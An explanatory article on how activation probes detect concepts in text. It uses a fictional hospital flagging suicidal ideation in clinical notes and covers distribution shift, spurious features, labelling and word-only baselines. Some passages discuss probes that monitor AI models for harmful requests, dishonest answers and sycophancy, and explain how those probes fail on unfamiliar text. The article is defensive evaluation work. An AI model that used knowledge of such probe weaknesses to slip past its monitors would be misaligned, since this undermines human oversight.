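# Testing whether concept probes still work on clinical and other safety-critical text

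## Probes and what changes when the text changes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input and returns a score for whether the text has some property, called a concept. The concept might be a request for help with a cyberattack, a false medical claim, or a patient's thoughts of suicide. Training changes only the classifier, not the language model. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the idea for image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer and compared these classifiers to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

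Alain and Bengio used probes to understand networks, but developers now also want them to monitor text for danger. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind built probes that look for cyberattack requests in prompts to its Gemini models. Probes are cheap to run because they add very little work to what the model already computes, whereas a second language model that reads every prompt could double the bill. The team also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

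That problem is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the text a probe learned from and the text it is used on. Probes often score near-perfectly on new samples of familiar text and much worse on other text, which in a hospital can lead to a missed patient.

Suppose a hospital wants to flag clinical notes that record current suicidal thoughts. The hospital, its notes and its figures are fictional, but the need is real. Vance, Way and colleagues (2025), in *Natural language processing to identify suicidal ideation and anhedonia*, point out that structured scales do not regularly capture suicidal ideation, though the free text of clinical notes may. The hospital's staff collect positive examples from the psychiatric crisis team, who write on a crisis form with headings for risk and safety planning. Under one heading a nurse might write "SI x 2 wks, no plan", where SI means suicidal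 ideation. The negative examples come from routine follow-up visits and are written on a routine form. The staff used these sources because that was where the notes were, and did not intend the difference in forms to matter.

### From a note to a score

A language model splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes the list, with each layer recomputing it based on the surrounding text. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and in a mid-sized model it holds a few thousand numbers.

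Someone who builds a probe has to pick a layer. Kramár and colleagues used a middle layer, which is a common choice. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) gives some support for this choice, because probes for true and false statements were most accurate in the middle layers of every model tested. A note also has many tokens but needs a single score, so the builder must combine the tokens' information, for instance by averaging.

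A linear probe turns an activation x into a score like this:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant b to get the score. Training sets only b and the vector of weights, w. This vector is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a note's activation lies.

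There are two usual ways to find w. Logistic regression feeds the score through the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and treats the result as the probability that the concept is present. It then adjusts w and b until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. The other way needs no fitting. It takes the average activation of the positive notes, subtracts the average activation of the negative notes, and uses the difference as w:

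w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call the difference-of-means probe a mass-mean probe. It can disagree with logistic regression when a second feature overlaps with the concept in activation space, because logistic regression tilts its direction to reduce the interference. A difference-of-means probe can make a similar correction by multiplying its direction, w, by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations scatter around their class averages. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and the same scatter in both classes, the corrected direction is exactly the one logistic regression finds. The choice of method therefore matters less than one might hope, as the worked example below shows.

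### Counting the errors

The hospital sets a threshold and flags every note that scores above it. Suppose 40 of 1,000 notes record current suicidal thoughts, and the probe flags 36 of them and 96 of the other 960. It therefore flags 90% of the notes that contain the concept, which is its sensitivity, and 10% of the notes that don't, which is its false positive rate. A lower threshold would catch more of the 40 but also raise more false alarms.

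Because both rates depend on the threshold, researchers often also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive note scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Below 0.5, the probe tends to score negative notes above positive ones. Clinical researchers call this measure the C-statistic.

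AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every patient's score rose by five points, AUROC would not change, but the old threshold could flag nearly everyone. AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between a probe's predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies.

### Three kinds of shift

Text can change in several ways that call for different responses. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) sorts these changes into three basic types, using X for the inputs and Y for the outcome or label.

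**The inputs change.** The distribution of X differs between the old data and the new, which Wan and colleagues call covariate shift. This can happen, for example, when clinicians start using AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared notes from annual check-ups in Massachusetts. Notes written with an AI scribe averaged 13,629 characters, against 7,932 for notes written without one in the same period. A language model that rated the symptoms in each note gave the AI-scribed notes higher ratings in all six domains, even though the two groups of patients had the same average score, 1.2, on a standard depression questionnaire. Perhaps the scribes record real symptoms that busy clinicians leave out. The direction of such a shift is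 hard to predict. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that scribes made emergency notes shorter, by about 690 characters.

**The prevalence changes.** Prevalence is the share of all texts in which the concept is present, and Wan and colleagues call a change in it prior probability shift. It can vary widely within one hospital. Cotter, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting*, studied a medical centre in the southeastern United States where nurses screened every patient aged 12 or over. Among adults with a psychiatric or substance-use diagnosis, 13.2% reported current thoughts of killing themselves, compared with 0.2% of adult orthopaedic patients. If positive notes looked the same in both groups, and so did negative notes, a probe moved from the first group to the second would keep its AUROC, sensitivity and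 false positive rate, but a much smaller share of its flags would be correct.

In practice, the notes usually change in character. Wan and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis that researchers developed on patients in secondary care. Its sensitivity and specificity both fell in primary care, where the condition is rarer. A change in prevalence alone would not have lowered either measure, so the patients with thrombosis and those without it must also have differed between the two settings.

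**The meaning of the label changes**, so the same text can get a different label. Suppose the hospital takes its labels for suicidal ideation from billing codes. *Multi-site medical record review for validation of intentional self-harm coding* suggests changing American coding guidance so that coders could record suicidal ideation in addition to a diagnosis of intentional self-harm. The note of a patient who has taken an overdose and still wants to die could then go from negative to positive even though its wording stayed the same, and no probe could predict that from the text.

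Wan and colleagues class this last case as concept shift, which covers any change in the probability of Y given X. The "concept" in their term is unrelated to the concept a probe detects. Their broad definition is useful because the link between an activation and a label can change even when everyone agrees on what the label means.

### A worked example with two coordinates

In a simplified example, the activation has only two coordinates. The concept coordinate responds to suicidal thoughts, and the format coordinate responds to the form the note is written on. Routine notes without suicidal thoughts average 0 on both coordinates. Crisis notes with suicidal thoughts average 1 on the concept coordinate and 3 on the format coordinate. Individual notes vary around these averages independently on each coordinate, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

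The direction w is the difference between the class means, (1, 3). Logistic regression would give the same direction, since both classes have the same scatter and do not overlap, so switching methods does not help here.

On training text, the average scores of the two classes differ by

1×1 + 3×3 = 10

and nine of those ten points come from the form. The noise in a single score has a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²) = √10, or about 3.16. AUROC compares two notes, so the relevant noise is that of a difference between two scores, √20, or about 4.47. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z,

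AUROC = Φ(10 / 4.47) = Φ(2.24) ≈ 0.99.

A probe that used the format coordinate alone would reach Φ(3/√2), about 0.98, on the same text. Reading the concept adds almost nothing to the score, so this excellent result is almost no evidence of whether the probe reads the concept.

Now the hospital moves everyone onto a single form. Format no longer differs between the classes, so the gap between the average scores shrinks from 10 to 1 and the AUROC falls to Φ(1/4.47), about 0.59. The concept coordinate is as informative as before, so a probe that used it alone, with w = (1, 0), would reach Φ(1/√2), about 0.76, on both the old and new text. The trained probe does worse because it gives the format coordinate, which is now only noise, three times as much weight as the concept coordinate.

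The result would be worse if the forms swapped. Suppose the follow-up clinic adopts the detailed crisis form for every visit, while the crisis team, short of time, switches to the routine one. The gap becomes 1 − 9 = −8, and the AUROC drops to Φ(−8/4.47), about 0.04, so the note without suicidal thoughts gets the higher score in roughly 96 of every 100 pairs.

The error rates are more alarming than the AUROC. Suppose the hospital had put its threshold at 5, halfway between the two average scores in training, and left it there:

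| Text | Gap in average score | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 | 0.99 | 94% | 6% |
| Every note on the crisis form | 1 | 0.59 | 94% | 90% |
| Every note on the routine form | 1 | 0.59 | 10% | 6% |
| Forms swapped | −8 | 0.04 | 10% | 90% |

Standardising on the crisis form overwhelms staff with false alarms. With the routine form, the system misses nine patients in ten, and staff can easily mistake the lack of alarms for a sign that it is working. The AUROC is 0.59 in both cases. A probe that used only the concept coordinate, with its own halfway threshold, would have a sensitivity of 69% and a false positive rate of 31% in every row. That is mediocre, and on training text it would perform much worse than the probe that fails here.

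The format coordinate tracks a surface feature, an aspect of wording, layout, length or style that can change while the concept stays the same. It is also a spurious feature in this training set because it correlates with the label there but not reliably elsewhere. High accuracy on text like the training set does not show which feature the probe learned.

Real clinical data can have much the same structure. In *Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes*, Bunnell, Tsalatsanis and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks and simpler models to detect intentional self-harm in notes from a Florida health system. The models took the words themselves as input, and none was an activation probe. The best networks reached an AUROC of 0.99 on later patients from the same system. But patients with self-harm codes averaged 11.6 notes each, against 1.98 for the comparison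 patients. The most common note type was the emergency department note for patients with self-harm codes and the progress note for the comparison group.

The researchers ranked word stems by importance using one of the simpler models, a random forest with an AUROC of 0.98. The top two were "ed", the usual abbreviation for emergency department, and "suicid". Next came "act", "ba" and "baker", which relate to the Baker Act, Florida's law on emergency mental health detention. One would hope to see "suicid" on the list, but the Baker Act terms would be of little use outside Florida. The ranking doesn't prove that the networks relied on note type or local law, especially since it comes from a different model, but an AUROC of 0.99 can't settle whether they did. The researchers also say that they could not test a trained model at another site.

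### What the model represents and what the probe reads

A probe can fail on new text for two reasons. The model may not represent the concept in that kind of text, in which case no probe on those activations will work. Or the model may represent the concept well, but the probe measures something else. In the worked example, the failure was entirely due to the probe, because the concept coordinate never changed.

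Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found a similar pattern in real models. They trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, then tested them on data progressively less like the training data. Their measure runs from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect ordering of the answers. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a simple probe on middle-layer activations scored 0.63 on familiar data, 0.46 when its training mix left out the test dataset, and 0.32 when it was trained on one dataset from a different task. For long answers the corresponding scores were 0.32, 0.03 and 0.04. Linear probes could still do well when the researchers trained and tested them within each kind of data, so the activations still contained information about correctness, but in a different direction from the one the original probes had learned.

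Marks and Tegmark tested a real counterpart to the swapped forms, using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and their negations. For the plain city statements, truth correlates with how probable the model finds the text (0.85). For the negated ones the correlation is negative (−0.63), because "France" is the most likely ending for "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the statement false. A probe they trained to separate probable from improbable text classified truth accurately on some datasets but did worse than chance on others, especially where the correlation was negative. Training on statements together with their opposites made truth probes generalise better. In the larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95% accuracy. This is decent evidence that those models represent something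 like truth in general, at least for short and uncontroversial sentences.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use other features even when the model represents the concept cleanly. They assume the best possible conditions, in which the concept has its own coordinates and those coordinates alone separate the classes perfectly. Even then, a classifier that maximizes the margin between the classes will put some weight on another feature if that feature also separates the cases nearest the boundary. The extra weight pushes those cases further from the boundary and so widens the margin. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it runs for long enough on separable data. The extra feature does not improve the probe's accuracy here, whereas using the form did in the two-coordinate example.

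Most probes probably detect a mix of the concept and the surface features that usually accompany it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes for harmful requests on a set of prompts in which the safe ones deliberately contain alarming words. The probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, so they were detecting more than vocabulary. On a second set, they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

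The fictional hospital could try to tell the two explanations apart by labelling some notes from the new setting and training a new probe on them. If the new probe also fails, the model may have no representation of suicidal thoughts in those notes that a linear probe can use, or there may be too few labelled notes to find one. If the new probe succeeds where the old one failed, the information is probably there and the old probe missed it. This isn't certain, because the new probe may have learned the forms and writing habits particular to the new setting instead.

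## Defining the concept and collecting the text

Labelling requires a definition that two people can apply to the same note with the same result. "Current suicidal thoughts" is too vague, because two people could disagree about whether it covers a note that reads "denies SI today, some thoughts two days ago".

The label should describe the note rather than the patient. *Before the Labels* (2026) explains why, using ScAN, a collection of 12,759 notes labeled for suicide attempts and suicidal ideation, from 669 patients at a Boston hospital. A clinical note mixes the patient's account with the clinician's observations, earlier records and wording the institution requires, so ScAN's labels reflect what clinicians documented, which may differ from what patients were thinking.

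The fictional hospital might label a note positive if it states that the patient has thought about ending their own life, or wished to be dead, in the seven days before the note's date. The note above is positive under this rule. Seven days is somewhat arbitrary, but with a fixed number labellers don't have to guess what "current" means.

### Hard cases

Most difficult notes come down to three questions, which annotators answered phrase by phrase for 724 emergency visits in *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm*. Does the phrase refer to the patient or to someone else? Is it about the present or the past? Does it affirm the thoughts or deny them? The hospital could write its answers into a table like this one, with invented notes:

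| Text in the note | Label | Extra code |
|---|---|---|
| "Denies suicidal ideation" | Negative | Denied |
| "SI in 2019, none since" | Negative | Past |
| "Brother died by suicide" | Negative | Other person |
| "SI x 2 wks", word for word as in a note from March | A clinician decides | Copied |
| "Suicidal ideation:" with nothing after it | Negative | Not recorded |

The extra code takes seconds to add and later lets the hospital measure the false positive rate for each kind of negative. Separate rates are useful because each kind can turn a keyword into a spurious feature.

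**Denials.** In *Screening pregnant women for suicidal behavior in electronic medical records*, chart review confirmed suicidal behavior in only 30% of the women whom language-processing software had flagged. Many false alarms came from lines such as "suicidal behavior: none", which the software did not recognize as negations. A probe can acquire a similar fault from its training data. If staff at the routine clinic seldom ask about suicide, "suicidal ideation" will appear in most positive notes and few negative ones, so training will do little to make the probe distinguish reports from denials. It may then flag half the notes from an emergency department where nurses ask every patient. The negatives therefore need plenty of denials. Some positives should also contain "denies", as in "SI most days, denies plan", or the probe may learn to treat that word as evidence against suicidal ideation.

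Whether a keyword is spurious depends on how the concept is defined. *Identifying Suicide Ideation and Suicidal Attempts in a Psychiatric Clinical Research Database* looked for patients with any record of suicidal ideation, past or present, so it was enough to find words beginning "suicid" and "ideat" in the same sentence with no negating term. The same rule would not work for the fictional hospital, which needs to detect current thoughts and whose crisis nurses routinely record old episodes. Unless the negative examples also include such histories, the probe will treat "previous overdose" as evidence of current thoughts.

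The software in *Predictive structured–unstructured interactions in EHR models* tags family history separately from the patient's own. If only the crisis form asks about relatives, "brother died by suicide" will appear almost only in positive notes. The probe could then wrongly flag a note about a grieving patient at the routine clinic.

When a note contains text copied from an earlier one, the note alone may not show whether that text is still true. A labeller with the full chart can see that "SI x 2 wks" (suicidal ideation for two weeks) has stood unchanged since March, but the probe receives only today's note. Two notes with identical wording could therefore get opposite labels, and no probe could learn to tell them apart. Software could mark passages that repeat an earlier note before the notes go to the labellers or the probe. Deleting the passages would be riskier, since a nurse may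 copy a line because it is still true. Copying also inflates the weight of incidental words, such as the name of a medication in a paragraph that recurs in twelve of one patient's positive notes.

**Empty headings.** Every crisis form has the printed heading "Suicidal ideation:", so in the hospital's first dataset the heading predicts the label almost perfectly, whether or not anyone filled it in. A blank entry should have its own code because it doesn't mean the patient said no; the nurse may have skipped the question.

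### Checking the labellers

Two people should label each note independently. In the paediatric study, two child psychiatrists reviewed the visits the annotators disagreed on. If disagreements are concentrated in one kind of note, the definition probably needs another rule.

Raw agreement is a poor measure for a rare concept. If two labellers each marked 4% of notes positive at random, they would agree on about 92% of the notes (0.04² + 0.96²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the maximum possible agreement above chance.

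Labelling is slow. In *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, which used emergency triage comments from two Australian hospitals, annotation and audits took up to 20 person-hours per 1,000 notes. At that rate, the fictional hospital would need 20 person-hours to find 40 positive notes if the prevalence were 4%. If the prevalence were 0.2%, finding the same number would require labelling 20,000 notes, which would take 400 person-hours.

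The hospital could save time by searching for keywords first. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* did this, labeling 8,247 entries that a list of terms had flagged. But a note that says "would rather not wake up" may contain none of the terms, so the hospital should also label a random sample of the notes its search doesn't flag. The study's requirement that language be first-person, current and authentic is also useful. A hospital that wanted to screen patients' own messages would need some version of the authenticity requirement, since people joke about killing themselves.

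### What each source of text leaves out

Real records have the right abbreviations, forms and omissions, but positives are rare, privacy rules restrict access, and nobody can label a patient's thought if no clinician asked about it. Public benchmarks take less work because they are already labelled, but the labels follow someone else's definition and the text often comes from a single place, as in ScAN, which covers one hospital.

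A language model can write any number of examples without exposing a patient, but a probe may look excellent on more text from the same model and still miss what that text leaves out. In *Measuring the gap*, Cornelius and Rinaldi (2026) had small language models write clinical fragments, then trained other models on them to find identifying details. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. With 20,000 training fragments, the scores on new synthetic text ranged from 0.88 for names to nearly 1.00 for addresses and contact details. On real clinical notes they were 0.43 for dates, 0.30 for names, 0.10 for contact details and 0.03 for addresses. The fragments averaged about 60 tokens and the real notes 859. Although the study used fully retrained models rather than probes, a probe trained on tidy fragments faces the same gap between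 synthetic and real text. Models trained on mixtures with 20% to 60% synthetic text did better on unfamiliar datasets than models trained on real text alone. The real text in those mixtures was legal, however, so the result is weak evidence about adding synthetic notes to a hospital's own.

Generated text does allow more control. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a sentence from an old book and asked for two new ones with the same structure, one that expressed a concept such as ambition and one that did not. They then relabelled everything with a second prompt, which they had refined to more than 90% accuracy on at least 360 hand-labelled examples, and kept only pairs with opposite labels. The hospital could do the same with two versions of a crisis form, one recording suicidal thoughts and the other a denial of them. Texts with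 the same structure can still differ in vocabulary, though. For ambition, a probe reached 87% accuracy on averaged word vectors that the model had not yet processed in context.

### Datasets with only one label

The hospital's first collection has a worse problem than any of these gaps. Every crisis note is labeled positive and every routine note is labeled negative, so anything that identifies a note's source also predicts its label.

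Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, examined this hazard in 18 public datasets used to train detectors of malicious prompts. Merging two closely related datasets left 17, of which six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the raw activations 89% of the time, so a probe could easily learn to recognize the dataset rather than malicious content. Including both kinds of prompt in each dataset does not fully solve the problem, because probes also lost accuracy on unfamiliar datasets that contained both.

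*Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (Schuler and Schuler, 2026) gives the clearest example of the damage. A network trained to separate mutant mice from normal ones, using skull scans pooled from 23 studies, reached an AUROC of 0.927. Most of the normal mice came from studies that had no mutants, and the network misclassified only 4% of those in the test set, compared with 68% of the normal mice from studies that included mutants. A classifier given only the study each mouse came from matched the network's accuracy of 87%. On the studies with both kinds of mouse, the network's AUROC fell to 0.729. The random split did not reveal the problem because the same studies appeared in both the training and test data.

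The hospital therefore needs negative notes from the crisis team and positive notes from the follow-up clinic, and more than a few of each. Suppose there are equal numbers of crisis and routine notes, and 90% of the crisis notes but only 10% of the routine notes are positive. A classifier that uses only the form is still right 90% of the time. The staff should aim for a similar proportion of positive notes in each source when they train, and calculate the AUROC within each source when they test.

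### A probe trained entirely on model-written text

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a concept probe transfers to other text. The concept was a "high-stakes" interaction, one in which a language model's output could have serious real-world consequences.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples. When the team asked it directly for high- and low-stakes messages, the messages relied on words that gave away the label. So the team first had GPT-4o write pairs of situations, such as a chemical plant polluting a coast and a school compost project losing volunteers. It then turned each pair into two messages that were as similar as possible, varying the tone, length, style and language from pair to pair. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the team discarded messages rated 4 to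 7 or rated with low confidence. They then removed the messages that relied most on giveaway words. Word choice still revealed much about the stakes, since a classifier that only counted words reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data.

The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. One of the best was an attention probe, which learns both how to score each token and how much weight to give it. The six test sets contained chatbot conversations, medical transcriptions, doctor–patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and synthetic records of models using software tools. The mean AUROC on these sets was 0.916, compared with more than 0.99 on new text from the training source.

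This is good evidence that a probe can transfer from generated messages to quite different text. The training messages averaged about 100 tokens and the medical transcriptions nearly 800. But the tests were easier than real hospital use, because the team had removed ambiguous cases and balanced the two classes. Even so, at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes ones. At those rates, it would find 17 of the fictional hospital's 40 positive notes.

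GPT-4o labelled the test sets as well as the training data, so the probe may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. To check the labels, team members rated 20 samples from each test set, with two people rating each sample. They agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with each other only 77.6% of the time. This gap could arise if GPT-4o were always right and each person erred independently 13.3% of the time. Two people would then agree on 0.867² + 0.133², or about 77%, of samples.

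The argument here relies heavily on the assumption that GPT-4o and the raters make independent errors. If the same alarming phrase misled both, their agreement would hide the mistake. The samples were also few, and they came from data with the cases GPT-4o found ambiguous already removed.

Of the six sets, the mental health posts are the closest to the hospital's concept, and the probes did worse on them than nearly every language-model classifier in the comparison. McKenzie and colleagues say they do not know why. In one of the false positives they describe, the writer says that depression makes them want to kill themselves, then describes a way of venting and politely thanks the reader. The post counts as a false positive only because GPT-4o labelled it low-stakes, and a clinician using the hospital's definition might well give it the same label the probe did.

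Other errors were clearly the probe's. It flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit, and phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered its score in serious situations. On the test sets with spare labelled examples, McKenzie and colleagues raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94 by adding 32 real examples from the target setting, and to above 0.97 with 256.

### How many examples a probe needs

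Two studies address this question. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared three concepts: high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. He trained probes on 10 to 590 generated examples, using text from four language models and activations from four others, and tested them on 14 datasets. To each learning curve he fitted

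A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where n is the number of examples, L the starting AUROC, U the level the curve approaches and k its steepness. When n equals m, the probe has made half of its eventual gain. The median m was 22 examples for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction following.

For every concept, 7 to 17 training examples were enough for half the gain when they came from the same kind of conversation as the test, so instruction following was no harder to learn within one kind. However, probes for instruction following transferred less well between kinds. Probes trained on one kind of generated conversation and tested on the others averaged an AUROC of 0.98 for high stakes, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction following.

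Checkervarty turns this into a rule for budgeting. If a concept has K kinds and the transfer AUROC is T, a mixed training set needs roughly

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind. With five kinds of note and a T of 0.8, the hospital would get R = 2.6, or about 18 to 44 examples for half the gain. The rule is rough. For instruction following it gives 3, whereas the measured value was about 5.

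Probes for suicidal ideation may behave more like probes for instruction following than probes for high stakes. Each instruction dataset contained a different kind of failure, and a note can likewise be negative because it records a denial, a history or a bereavement. A probe trained on one kind of negative may not recognize the others, so the hospital should generate examples of all three and measure T.

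Generating more examples cannot make up for what the generator leaves out. On medical transcriptions, high-stakes probes trained on examples generated from detailed prompts scored 0.974 with 80 examples and only 0.980 with 590. Those prompts described the test datasets, and Checkervarty used separate labelled examples from the same sources as the tests to decide when to stop training. A hospital with no labelled notes could not write such prompts or choose a stopping point this way.

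The other study, by contrast, used real examples but very few positives. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from language models. They gave each probe 1 to 10 positives and either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). For the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit nearly disappeared.

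They also had a language model write more spam from the real examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but increasing them tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse on average, perhaps because the probes began to learn the language model's style.

The results support clinical use less than the title suggests. Spam is an easy concept, and the team kept only emails that the model itself could classify correctly. When they tested the email probes on text messages, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate by 0.031. The method is worth trying when a hospital has a few confirmed positives and many negatives from the same clinics and forms as the positives. If all the negatives came from the routine clinic, the probe would mostly learn to recognise that clinic.

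### Splits to fix before training

The hospital should decide which notes to keep out of training before anyone fits a probe. A random split is not enough, because the training and held-out notes would share patients, clinicians and forms.

All of one patient's notes belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise a paragraph that a nurse copied forward could appear in both, and the probe could score well by matching it. The hospital should also reserve for testing at least one whole site, such as an outlying clinic, along with some authors and one template. Each reserved group needs both positive and negative notes, or its results will provide little evidence about the concept. These groups will overlap. If a patient has visited both the reserved clinic and the main hospital, the simplest solution is to remove that patient's notes from the training data.

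A model-written variation of a real note should go in the same data split as the original, and the people who write the generation prompts should not look at the test notes.

One set of domain text should stay untouched until the final test. It should be a random sample from the setting where the probe will run, with the natural prevalence and the ambiguous notes left in, and clinicians should label it. It also needs enough positive notes to estimate sensitivity precisely. If the probe catches 36 of 40 positive notes, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%. Once anyone uses the results to change the layer, the threshold or the training data, the set becomes development data, and the next final test needs new notes.

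## Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the words

A probe can score well on held-out notes while detecting little more than keywords. To check for this, the fictional hospital can train a word-only baseline, a second classifier that uses the words of the same notes but no activations, and compare its score with the probe's.

### Two baselines

The usual word-only baseline uses TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It turns each note into a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary:

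number = (times the word occurs in the note) × ln(all notes / notes containing the word)

If 950 of 1,000 notes contain "patient", each occurrence adds only 0.05. If 60 contain "SI", each occurrence adds 2.8. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each word, just as it would for each number in an activation.

A weak baseline makes the probe look better than it is, so the hospital should try several baselines and keep the strongest. For the harmful-request probes, Tsatsos tried single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. Character sequences worked best. They might also suit clinical notes, which are full of abbreviations and misspellings. Word pairs would let the baseline tell "denies SI" from "reports SI". *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adopts the rule that a probe is evidence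 of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline.

Selecting the layer by test score and training on few labels can also tilt the comparison towards the probe. Trying 30 layers and reporting the best test score gives the probe 30 chances and the baseline one, so the hospital should choose the layer on separate validation notes. With few labels, the baseline may be undertrained. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text reached an AUROC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples but only 0.836 with 500. A probe that wins with 100 labelled notes may win only because it needs less data. That is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that the activations contain anything a well-trained word classifier would miss.

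The second baseline should see only length and formatting. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) show why both this baseline and word counts are needed. They studied ten collections of scientific text used to test detectors of machine-written prose. Their classifier used 27 features, such as sentence length, punctuation and line breaks, none of which identified a word. On three collections of abstracts, its F1 score was 0.951 to 0.997, against 0.88 to 0.92 for word counts. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, while most of the generated ones were a single block of text. On three other collections, four formatting features did barely better than guessing, but word counts separated the classes almost perfectly.

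For the hospital, the second baseline could use the note's length, number of lines, share of capital letters and number of blank fields. Both baselines need the same training and test patients as the probe. The word classifier's largest weights are also worth reading. If "safety planning" ranks above "suicidal", the classifier has probably learned to recognize the crisis form.

A small gap between the probe and the word-only classifier may be due to chance. To check, the hospital can resample its test patients with replacement many times, recalculate both AUROCs on each resample, and count how often the gap disappears. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which studies models that flatter or agree with the user too readily, a classifier using word counts scored only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe for one model and 0.03 to 0.08 below it for another. The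 researchers conclude that the activations, particularly in the second model, capture some structure they could not recover from the text alone.

A model computes its activations from the text, so anything they add beyond word counts must come from word order, context or the model's background knowledge. A better text classifier might also capture these.

### What the activations add

Subtracting the word classifier's score from the probe's can mislead, because the two may be right about different notes. Suppose the word classifier gets 85 of 100 notes right and the probe gets 80. If the probe is right about 10 of the 15 notes that the word classifier gets wrong, the activations contain information that the word counts lack, even though the probe's overall score is lower.

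Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose training one classifier on the baseline's features alone and another on those features together with the activations:

gain = performance(words + activations) − performance(words)

Conditional probing measures what the activations add to the information in the words themselves. In the language model RoBERTa, subtracting a word-only baseline's score from the probe's score suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Using conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues found that only the part available from the word itself fades, while the part that depends on context persists.

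A classifier trained on thousands of activation values from a few hundred labelled notes can easily overfit. The hospital could reduce this risk by combining only two numbers per note, the word score and the probe score, both calculated on notes that neither classifier trained on.

Another approach is to hold the word score fixed and ask whether the probe's score still goes with the label. This is a partial correlation. If p stands for the probe's score, w for the word score and y for the label,

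r(p,y given w) = (r(p,y) − r(p,w)·r(w,y)) / √((1 − r(p,w)²)(1 − r(w,y)²))

In an invented example, the probe correlates 0.6 with the label and 0.8 with the word score, and the word score correlates 0.7 with the label. Controlling for the word score reduces the probe's correlation with the label from 0.6 to a partial correlation of (0.6 − 0.56)/√(0.36 × 0.51), or about 0.09. Even a larger partial correlation would not prove that the probe detects meaning, because a single score summarizes the words imperfectly and the probe may have picked up vocabulary that the score misses.

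### Pairs with the same words and different labels

The sharpest comparison uses texts in which the words cannot help. Consider two invented notes:

- "Reports SI, denies hearing voices"
- "Reports hearing voices, denies SI"

Consider the notes "reports SI but denies HI" and "reports HI but denies SI", where SI is suicidal ideation and HI is homicidal ideation. They contain the same five words, so a classifier that counts single words must give them the same score. A probe that detects current suicidal thoughts should score the first note higher. A baseline that counts word pairs could also separate them, since "denies SI" occurs only in the second note. The two notes in each test pair should therefore match on whatever features the strongest baseline uses.

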